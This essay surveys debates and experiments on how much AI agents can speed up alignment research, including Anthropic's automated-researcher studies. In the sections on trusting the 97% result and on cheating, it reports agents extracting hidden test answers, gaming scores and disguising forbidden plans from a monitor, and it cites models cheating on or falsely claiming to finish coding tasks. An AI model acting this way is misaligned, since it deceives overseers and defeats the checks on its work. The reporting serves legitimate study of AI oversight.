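The ten-person example team saved 90 hours a week after accounting for time spent correcting the AI's code. If the researchers spend all 90 on ideas and design, their time on that work grows from 60 hours to 150, two and a half times as much.

That is the most favourable case. Some of the time saved may go to supervising more agents or to optional work that AI has made easy. The people who used to write the code may not have the best ideas. Africa expects easier execution to raise the value of senior researchers with good judgement, and he advises funders to stop paying mainly for people who implement other people's plans.

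Coding and thinking are also hard to separate. The commenter on Clymer's post who doubted that AI without ideas could speed up safety work five to ten times argued that researchers often need to understand the details of how an experiment was implemented to learn anything from it. A researcher who writes the analysis code may notice that the model gives odd answers whenever a question contains a date. If an agent writes the code and reports an average, the researcher may never find out. Saving time on coding would then mean losing some ideas.

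### Wehner's scoring model

Even if all the premises hold to some extent, AI could still help capabilities research more. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner tries to predict which areas of AI research will first go ten times faster because of AI, making ten years of progress in one. He compares five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research, scoring each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A high score means that the factor makes the area easier to speed up. The averages below come from his published scores.

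| Factor | Weight | What a high score means | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | The tasks are short | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Insight or routine | 1.5 | The work is mostly routine engineering | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Data | 0.2 | AI can learn from many papers and open code | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Feedback | 2.5 | Success is easy to verify | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Compute or labour | 2.5 | The area lacks labour more than chips | 8.1 | 4.5 |
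| Scheming | 0.4 | A scheming AI would have little reason to sabotage it | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Incentive | 0.5 | Companies want to automate it | 4.0 | 9.1 |

An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven scores. Safety research averages 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scores highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. The two groups overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), interpretability (5.53) and AI control (5.78), which studies how to use untrusted AI safely, all score above better methods for pre-training (5.37), where progress depends heavily on chips.

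Wehner's method is subjective, and he spent about a week on it. He skimmed papers, read AI-generated reports on the daily work in each area, and gave his own scores. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores and took a weighted average, with his own counting 5 to the chatbots' combined 3. The chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores add less than three independent opinions would. Wehner warns that the result is sensitive to the weights, which he is unsure about. He also leaves out how far people can split up the work in each area and what people still have to do themselves.

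Feedback quality favours capabilities research by 1.18 points, almost as much as the whole 1.24-point gap. Compute offsets 1.05 points of this because safety research needs fewer chips. The rest of the gap comes mostly from routine work, scheming and incentives. When a commenter suggested that scheming was driving the result, Wehner replied that his conclusion would survive without it. Removing that factor does leave a gap of 0.94 points.

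A more serious problem is that an average lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Alignment theory gets 10 out of 10 for needing labour instead of chips, which accounts for 72% of its points. But a shortage of labour only helps if AI can do the labour, and Wehner's scores of 1.5 for routine and 1.4 for feedback suggest that AI can't do much of it yet. Without the compute factor, alignment theory would score 1.6, and the averages would be 4.0 for safety and 7.3 for capabilities. Wehner's model may therefore be too optimistic about safety research. The scores also give only a ranking, so a gap of 1.24 points does not show how many years safety would lag behind.

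In the most detailed objection, a commenter argued that long tasks will slow capabilities research more than alignment research, and later clarified that the issue is feedback. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, a developer can find out whether a new version is better only by giving it hard tasks that take a long time. The developer must either put a lot of effort into speeding up the tests or find a quick substitute for them. The commenter exempted work on training efficiency, where the model's ability stays the same, and pre-training, which already has a good, quick measure. Alignment researchers have always used substitutes. For example, nobody can run the natural test of whether an AI is only pretending to be aligned, which would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does.

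As a rough check, if feedback in the three remaining capabilities areas became as poor as it is in the average safety area, the gap in Wehner's model would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.62, and capabilities research would still be ahead. The objection also concerns how quickly a test gives an answer, but a ten-minute test of honesty may still measure the wrong thing.

### A speedup that shrank in two months

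In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher describes how a speedup estimate can depend on the stage of a project. He once thought only dangerously capable AI could make safety research ten times faster, but he changed his mind after looking at how his team spent its time.

The team was working on parameter decomposition, a way of studying a neural network by breaking its parameters into simpler parts. It tested the current version of its method on toy models, very small networks built for experiments, by training them repeatedly with different settings. The researchers then used the measurements and plots to try to work out what was going wrong. Then they ran more settings or changed the training method, and began again.

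A bigger first round of experiments would not have let the team avoid repeated rounds. The team had more than 20 possible changes to the training process, and it wanted to know how the settings affected each other as well as which combination scored best. Very wide searches took too long to run and produced more output than people could absorb.

The researcher proposed having many AI agents each run this loop a few times. He expected them to lose their way if they continued longer. People would read results selected by the AI and decide where the agents should look next. He thought inventing good changes to the training method was too hard for the models of the time, though one of several AI suggestions might give a strong researcher an idea. He estimated that six to twelve months of work on the tools, without any progress in the models, could make his research 3 to 5 times faster than it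 had been a year earlier. He thought the speedup in the most recent month or two might have been 1.5 to 2 times.

In an update two months later, he said he still believed the estimate for the work he had been doing when he made it, but that the same project had become much harder to speed up. With six to twelve months of better tools, he now expected to be only 1.5 to 2 times faster than the same baseline.

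The main change was that the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three. The measurements were also less clear, so people had to think harder about which variants to try and what the results meant. An eight-hour day has room for eight one-hour runs, one after another, but only two three-hour runs. Agents can start the next run promptly, even at night, but they can't shorten the training without more chips or a better method.

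By Amdahl's law, if the agents' part took no human time, a speedup of 3 to 5 would mean that they had taken over 67% to 80% of the work, and a speedup of 1.5 to 2 would mean 33% to 50%.

The researcher had thought that AI's speedup of safety research depended mostly on how conceptual the work was. He considered his own project more conceptual than most, so he expected a larger average gain elsewhere. His update makes this reasoning less convincing. He worked on the same agenda, parameter decomposition, in both months, but the gain fell, largely because feedback became slower and harder to read. Alignment methods usually have to make the same move from toy models to real ones before they are useful, so estimates from early in a project are likely to be too high.

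A commenter agreed that researchers spend a ridiculous amount of time on "stupid stuff" but doubted it was easy to automate. They had already made the time between an experiment and its result quite short, and expected further gains to come from better infrastructure, not agents. Some of the estimated 3 to 5 times gain might therefore have been possible without AI, which is another case of the baseline problem. Neither person had measurements, and both of the researcher's estimates assumed that models would stop improving, so they don't cover what more capable AI could do.

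### Is ordinary safety research worth accelerating?

Even if AI makes empirical safety research several times faster, people disagree about whether that would do much to solve alignment.

The longest exchange under Clymer's post grew out of the dispute over a five- to tenfold speedup and turned to this question. On one side, a participant argued that safety teams' existing machine-learning research is valuable even without a deep theory of intelligence. The participant said it can make AIs much less likely to deliberately mislead the people testing them, and that people will eventually need to hand a lot of work to AIs that don't do that. The participant guessed that huge amounts of such research, done very well, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%.

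The critic thinks that alignment depends on understanding intelligence deeply, and knew of no way to solve it in which most of the necessary work was ordinary machine-learning experiments. If there were one, the critic asked, why not ask a funder to spend a billion dollars on it now? The reply was that much of the work is far easier once powerful AIs exist to experiment on, and that it is hard to verify and to scale up with money alone.

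The critic reasonably replied that if the work is hard for people to verify, it is also hard to know whether an AI has done it properly. The critic also thought a tenfold cut in risk was implausible, because many of the proposed methods would succeed or fail together. The participant defending ordinary research agreed that it was unclear whether AI would help on net, after accounting for the effort of supervising it. Both called their positions guesses.

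The underlying disagreement is about "slop", research that looks good but is subtly wrong. Clymer argued that developers can train AI to look for subtle mistakes in its own work, to the extent that people can identify them. His critic answered that such training would produce work that looks careful, and that telling real care from apparent care takes time and expertise. When a later experiment will expose a mistake, slop only wastes some effort, but it matters more in conceptual work, where there may be no such experiment.

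### Automating the checkable part first

In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith proposes a "one-two punch" of automating checkable research first and then using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers suggest that the first step has begun for problems with a numerical score.

The second step would include testing methods that help people judge a piece of research directly, such as having an AI divide a long argument into smaller claims or debate another AI. It would also include studying the AI that produced the research. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence about how it would do on problems of difficulty 3, which people can't grade. Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception.

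Carlsmith doesn't expect these methods to work without limit. A large team of average online workers probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task is divided. But he only needs people to judge work at the level of the best human experts, not far beyond it. He is also somewhat reassured that companies will work on the same problem, because they will want AI to do biology and other sciences that are hard to grade. He admits that they may solve it too late to help alignment, or with AIs that are more likely to scheme.

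In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a critic argued that even ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. According to the critic, repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers, which differed because one of the studies rested on a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. The critic expected some empirical alignment studies to have the same fault, though nobody could tell in advance which ones.

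Carlsmith replied that work can take a lot of conceptual thought without being conceptual research in his sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made testable predictions. Similarly, when someone suggests that an experiment measures the wrong thing, others can usually run another experiment to find out.

The critic then raised a harder case, which is that a researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a safety argument is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, this resembles asking it for a better model design, where a developer also can't be sure that there wasn't an even better one. The comparison holds for how well AI searches, but a developer who misses a better design ends up with a slower model, while one who misses a flaw in a safety case may release a dangerous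 model. Carlsmith makes a similar point in his essay about why errors in alignment do more harm than errors elsewhere.

Another commenter suspected that capabilities research may be easier to automate, no matter how hard people work on alignment. A company can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by revenue, but it has to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, which is one reason he also wants developers to hold back on capabilities.

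### Where people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt both of Carlsmith's steps. They distinguish research tasks by how well people can supervise them. On crisp tasks, experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though people can still be good at judging them. Almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, but it is hard to write exact rules for doing so. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers to these tasks does not help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same way.

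Scientists have often judged badly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. In alignment, the equivalent test might be the release of a misaligned AI, which could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected the mistake.

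Such tasks can be hidden in the work that Carlsmith wants to automate first. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to choose which faults to look for, build situations that might reveal them, and decide how to interpret and present the results, even though each attack clearly works or fails. If agents later invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

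Bowkis and colleagues worry most about judging how much a measurable result, such as a score on an honesty test, reveals about a future AI's real aims, and how to combine many results into one estimate of the risk. They imagine ten papers that each offer some evidence that the next AI is not scheming but all share an assumption nobody has noticed.

Some invented numbers show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose reviewers start with a 50% chance of scheming and read ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that after reading them all, there is still a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher. The combined conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if every paper is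 done competently and reports its own uncertainty accurately.

People make the same mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make it harder to detect. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones people overlook. AI can also produce more papers than anyone can read carefully, and future alignment methods may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Milder warning signs already exist. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many of these errors today.

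This argument is about what is likely to happen. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they propose ways to find out. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that only experts can grade, then see which methods help the non-experts reach the right answer. They could also test agents on research completed after the agents' training data ended. Carlsmith would like automated researchers to run many experiments of this kind.

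The remaining disagreement is about what such experiments can establish. Carlsmith thinks good evidence from problems people can grade would justify considerable trust on problems they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure whether an ability carries over to a task that nobody can grade. The physics example works best when only difficulty changes from one level to the next. A question such as whether a safety case holds for a much more capable AI may differ in kind from any question with a known answer, so success on the graded problems would be weaker evidence.

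### Splitting the problem into short, checkable pieces

How much an agenda gains from AI depends partly on whether researchers can divide it into pieces short enough for AI to complete and clear enough for somebody to check. Wehner scores these two properties separately, and an agenda can have one without the other. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Safety area | Short tasks | Clear feedback | A piece that an agent could do |
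|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 7.6 | 3.6 | Write one new test task |
| Interpretability | 7.6 | 3.9 | Try one method with twenty settings |
| AI control | 6.3 | 4.4 | Invent one way for an AI to hide a flaw in code |
| Scalable oversight | 4.0 | 3.9 | Run debates on questions with known answers |
| Alignment theory | 2.1 | 1.4 | Look for a counterexample to one definition |

No safety area scores above 4.4 for feedback, even where the tasks are short, while research on training efficiency scores 9.1 for feedback and 6.1 for short tasks. An interpretability agent may finish its experiment in an hour and appear to make progress by explaining half of a model's behaviour, but the dangerous part may be in the other half.

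Work that divides into short tasks can't always be done in parallel. A hundred agents can each build a test for control research at the same time, even if every test takes a week. But in much of the theory of intelligence, researchers have to settle a central question before they can divide up the rest, however short the steps are.

A commenter on Wehner's post pointed out that mediocre AI output is sometimes good enough for control research. Control researchers can use large numbers of examples in which an AI inserts a hidden weakness into a program, even if those examples would fool only amateurs. Many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training, however, would probably not help capabilities researchers much. Wehner agreed that this favours control research and said it also helps tests for dangerous capabilities, but he did not add it to his model.

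Researchers can also make their problems easier to divide. Wehner recommends writing detailed proposals, so that AI needs less insight to carry them out, and building more models with deliberate faults. When researchers have planted a hidden aim in a model, they know what a detection method should find, so an agent can get clear feedback that an ordinary model would not provide.

After a problem is split into smaller questions, someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose a team divides a safety case into 20 questions and an AI answers each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 answers will be right only 36% of the time. A single wrong answer may be harmless or may undermine the whole case, and deciding which is another fuzzy judgement.

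These differences make it hard to put one date on the automation of alignment research. One estimate starts from the AI Futures Project's model, which assumes that an AI would need a time horizon of about 130 work-years to replace the coding staff of a leading AI company. If replacing alignment researchers required the same horizon, the model would predict that this would happen in about 2031.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar answer. At 2,000 hours a year, 130 work-years is 260,000 hours. Africa took METR's figure of 14.5 hours as the horizon in March 2026, though he suspected it was too high. Getting from there to 260,000 hours takes about 14 doublings. He considered three doubling times:

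| Doubling time | AI reaches 130 work-years |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Late 2029 |
| 129 days | Early 2031 |
| 210 days | Spring 2034 |

All the dates would change if alignment research needed a different horizon from coding, and there is no evidence that the two horizons are the same. The coding forecast is also unsettled, since one of the group's forecasters more recently projected that AI would replace the coders in spring 2028.

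AI could help with an agenda before any of these dates if the agenda splits into short enough tasks. GPT-5 could already do tasks of about three hours in 2025, so an agenda made of two-hour pieces has been within reach since then, at least in terms of length. If the smallest useful piece takes three months, or about 500 hours, the middle row's doubling time puts it within reach in early 2028. Both calculations use METR's 50% success rate, so even with a long enough horizon, people could use the work only if they could tell which half succeeded.

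## What AI has contributed to alignment research so far

In two experiments published in April and August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on alignment research for days without a person directing each step. These experiments are more direct evidence of what AI can do for alignment than coding statistics, because the agents did some of the research.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

Wen and colleagues ran the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale imitation of the problem people may face when supervising AI more capable than they are. A weak model, standing in for the human supervisors, labels a set of examples with many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may copy the mistakes, or it may draw on what it already knows and outperform the weak model.

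The experiment scores each training method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score on a test, and S is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels. C is the ceiling, the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that gets 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

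Researchers can calculate the ceiling only because they have the correct answers, which they hide from the agents. People supervising AI beyond their own ability wouldn't have those answers, so they could use a method from the experiment but couldn't measure how well it was working.

The teacher model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion. In the main task, the models compared two chatbot replies and predicted which was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days.

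### How the nine agents worked together

Each agent had its own isolated workspace but could post findings to a shared forum, upload code for the others to reuse, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents also had the code for the methods the two researchers had tuned, so they started roughly where the researchers had stopped.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human result. In preliminary tests, a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse than vague directions.

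One of the agents' methods, called overlap density, trains the strong model only on the half of the data where the teacher's labels best fit the way that model internally groups similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe it as "alien" compared with the agents' other ideas, most of which they found simple and intuitive. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

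### How far to trust the 97%

The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they could tune their methods to the test. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

Some agents also extracted correct answers from the server. An agent would change one prediction at a time and resubmit, and if the PGR rose, the new answer was right. The agents used this method to recover the answers to the five questions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

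On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, an agent ran the programs instead. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

Tasks the agents had not worked on give a fairer measure of the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding.

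The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was half a point and could have been noise, is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers tried the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences. So the failure is a warning about agents' methods in general, but it is weak evidence about whether the method behind the 97% would work at that scale.

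### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten known faults in small models through training. One was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing what people want.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

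1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method before it has any results, so that it can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or has the model learn from a more capable one.
4. The agent trains the target model.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result for the other agents.

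For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The benchmarks for deception test whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes, and its overall score is the geometric mean. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only the easiest one.

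The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On almost every fault, the trained models did better in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the conversation.

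The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer might not want to release a chatbot that is less deceptive but noticeably worse at following instructions.

### Against 28 human researchers

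For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The participants had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

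The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, however, they had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people submitted about four ideas per fault. If individual ideas from people and agents were equally good and their quality followed a bell curve, the best of four would typically be about one standard deviation above average and the best of 150 about 2.6, so the agents would usually win. The people also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, and researchers at leading companies may have more time and resources.

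One headline comparison makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

On deception, the best human idea was also very similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Refinements like this are much easier to find with scores for earlier versions.

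Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas made a good starting point. They gave 30 new runs one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

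This shows that one more idea, from someone who had not seen the agents' results, added little. The agents may still need human ideas, since every run began with a survey of research that was mostly human work. Vague directions, however, helped a great deal in the April experiment. Perhaps people help more by spreading the agents across different approaches than by telling them exactly what to try, but the two studies used different models and problems.

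### Cheating and misleading scores

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the records of all 1,601 methods for signs of cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

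Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots, so the 2.4% is a minimum. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

Legitimate methods can also score well without making a model much safer. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave a team of AI agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Equally capable agents improved the model by different amounts depending on how many benchmarks people had chosen.

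Chen and colleagues also compared scores with Petri audits, which rate deception from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model got 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking got 5.4, and the winning method got 5.7. The audit therefore showed no gain from the middle method to the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked just four methods for each of two faults, so it is unclear whether progress really stops.

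In one experiment, twelve AI agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the study's scale, but the researchers rejected it under their rules because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Without the limit on refusals, the agents would have produced a model that scored more than twice as high but was much less helpful.

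### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to improve a stronger one, which is closer to the use developers have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

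The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure compares a narrow job with a broad one, because the agent worked on ten faults and optimised for the audit that measured its success, whereas production training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour. Still, after the failed transfer in April, it is significant that an agent's solution worked on a model of commercial size.

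### Replications, later use and conceptual results

The code for both studies is public, but no outside group seems to have published a replication of either. Other researchers don't seem to have adopted any of the agents' methods. The August study reuses the April study's setup of parallel agents, shared findings and hidden test data, but not a training method that the agents discovered. Neither study reports that Anthropic used an agent's method to train a released model. That may be partly because both studies are recent.

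Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger experiment in which 936 agents, given no fixed score, spent 12 weeks producing one study each. Some studies covered subjects close to alignment, such as interpretability and the later stages of training language models. The agents chose the hypotheses and designs within broad themes that people had chosen.

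In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity and lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. One weakness of the scores is that at least some came from language models reading the text. The study also found that agents overlooked errors in their code when reviews covered only the text, and that reviewers caught more errors when they ran the code and data.

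No agent seems to have produced a result on a conceptual alignment problem that other researchers now rely on. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. Weak-to-strong supervision and most of the August study are empirical research, which Cotton-Barratt considers the most obvious fit for today's AI. The attempt to fix Opus 4.8 is closer to direct alignment work. Neither study asked an agent to work out what alignment should mean or whether a benchmark measures it.

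### What each definition would conclude

The April study provides enough data for a rough count of researcher equivalents. The two researchers spent 14 person-days reaching a PGR of 0.23. At that rate, they would have needed another 45 person-days to close the remaining 0.74. The agents did it in five days, so together they did the work of nine researchers, or one each. They were also 4.5 times as fast as the two researchers, who would have needed about 22 days.

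By these definitions, AI has passed the threshold on this task. A tenth agent would have supplied the ten equivalents needed to double the ten-person example team. Assuming steady progress probably understates the agents' contribution, since the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, and the two people might never have reached 0.97. On the other hand, the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and test them without limit.

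By the same calculation, the agents did about 360 hours of human work, far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. This alone doesn't show that AI has passed a time-horizon threshold, because a time horizon describes how often AI succeeds across many tasks, and this was a single problem that Anthropic had picked because it suited automation.

The automation share gives a different answer, because it includes the work on either side of the search for a method:

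| Step | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Choosing the test data and defining the score | People | People |
| Setting starting directions | People, vaguely | Agents |
| Inventing and testing methods | Agents | Agents |
| Looking for cheating | People | AI monitors, under rules that people wrote |
| Testing the results on larger models | People | People |
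| Judging what the results show | People | People |

People did a lot of work in the April study before and after the search. Anthropic wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played," which is true only of the search itself. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their test data hard to exploit, and afterwards they had to find out which results were genuine. In August, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before they accepted a benchmark. With three to five benchmarks plus a hidden one for each of the ten faults, that comes to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, not counting the rejected benchmarks. Many earlier research teams built the public benchmarks.

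Suppose the example team ran a similar project and spent 30% of its time choosing the problem and building the tests, 45% searching for methods, and 25% checking and writing up the results. These shares are invented. If agents did the whole search without using any human time, the project would speed up by a factor of 1.8 under Amdahl's law. If the larger number of new methods also doubled the time spent on checking and writing up, the speedup would fall to 1.25. A team could therefore truthfully report a speedup of 4.5 on the search and 1.25 on the project.

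Expert parity depends even more on what people fixed in advance. The August agents raised a given score more than experienced researchers' untested ideas did. Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Opus 4.8, open-ended research questions, and human reviewers rejected both resulting papers. The agent software and topics also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, and the reviewers criticised those decisions.

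The August study supports the same conclusion with better controls. Agents with the same abilities produced a method that generalised when people gave them several benchmarks, and a method that didn't when people gave them only one. Their contribution to alignment was limited by how well the score represented the fault, which people had determined before the agents began, and not by the speed of the search.

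Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of that work too. Given a few examples of a newly discovered fault, an AI would build a realistic test that reliably brings out the behaviour and that the model under test could not easily recognise as a test. Agents would then do some of the work that the table assigns to humans. People would still have to decide whether the new test measured the right thing, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to expect them to make some judgements of that kind badly.

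## Usefulness relative to the time remaining

On a time-relative definition, AI is useful enough when it lets people finish the alignment work they need before AI becomes dangerous. Dangerous here means able to escape human control, so that people could no longer correct mistakes they found afterwards. Whether a 4.5-fold speedup, like the one in Anthropic's April experiment, is useful enough depends on how much alignment work remains and how long people have to do it.

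### The sum

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment researchers still need ten years of work at today's pace, and that dangerous AI is three years away if capabilities also keep today's pace. Without any speedup, the researchers finish only three of those ten years of work. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast, they can do twelve years of work in that time, which is enough.

The same AI will probably speed up capabilities research too. If it doubles the pace, three years of progress take a year and a half, and the fourfold speedup yields only six years of alignment work. In general, let W be the alignment work still needed and D the time until danger, both in years at today's pace. Let s be the speedup of alignment research and c the speedup of capabilities. People finish in time if

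s × D / c ≥ W, which is the same as s / c ≥ W / D

Here W / D is 10 / 3, so alignment research has to speed up at least 3.3 times as much as capabilities.

| Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Years until danger | Years of alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The speedup AI gives alignment research can rise while the amount of work researchers finish before the danger arrives falls. Suppose the danger is three years away. An AI that doubles the speed of alignment research and leaves capabilities alone lets researchers finish six years' work in that time. If a newer model instead makes alignment research four times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the danger is only one year away, and researchers finish four years' work.

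The ratio also has a lower threshold of 1, below which people finish less alignment work before the danger arrives than they would have without AI. That comparison matters to a developer or government that can influence both speeds. The ten-person team in the example can't control how fast other companies move, so any speedup is better than none.

### Speedups that arrive late or keep growing

So far the speedup has started on the first day. If it arrives later, it has to be larger. Suppose AI gives no help for t years and leaves capabilities alone. The researchers then have 10 − t years of work left and 3 − t years to do it in:

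| Years before AI starts to help | Speedup needed from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 15 |

A team that waits until AI matches experts before using it may therefore need a much bigger speedup than a team that starts with a coding assistant.

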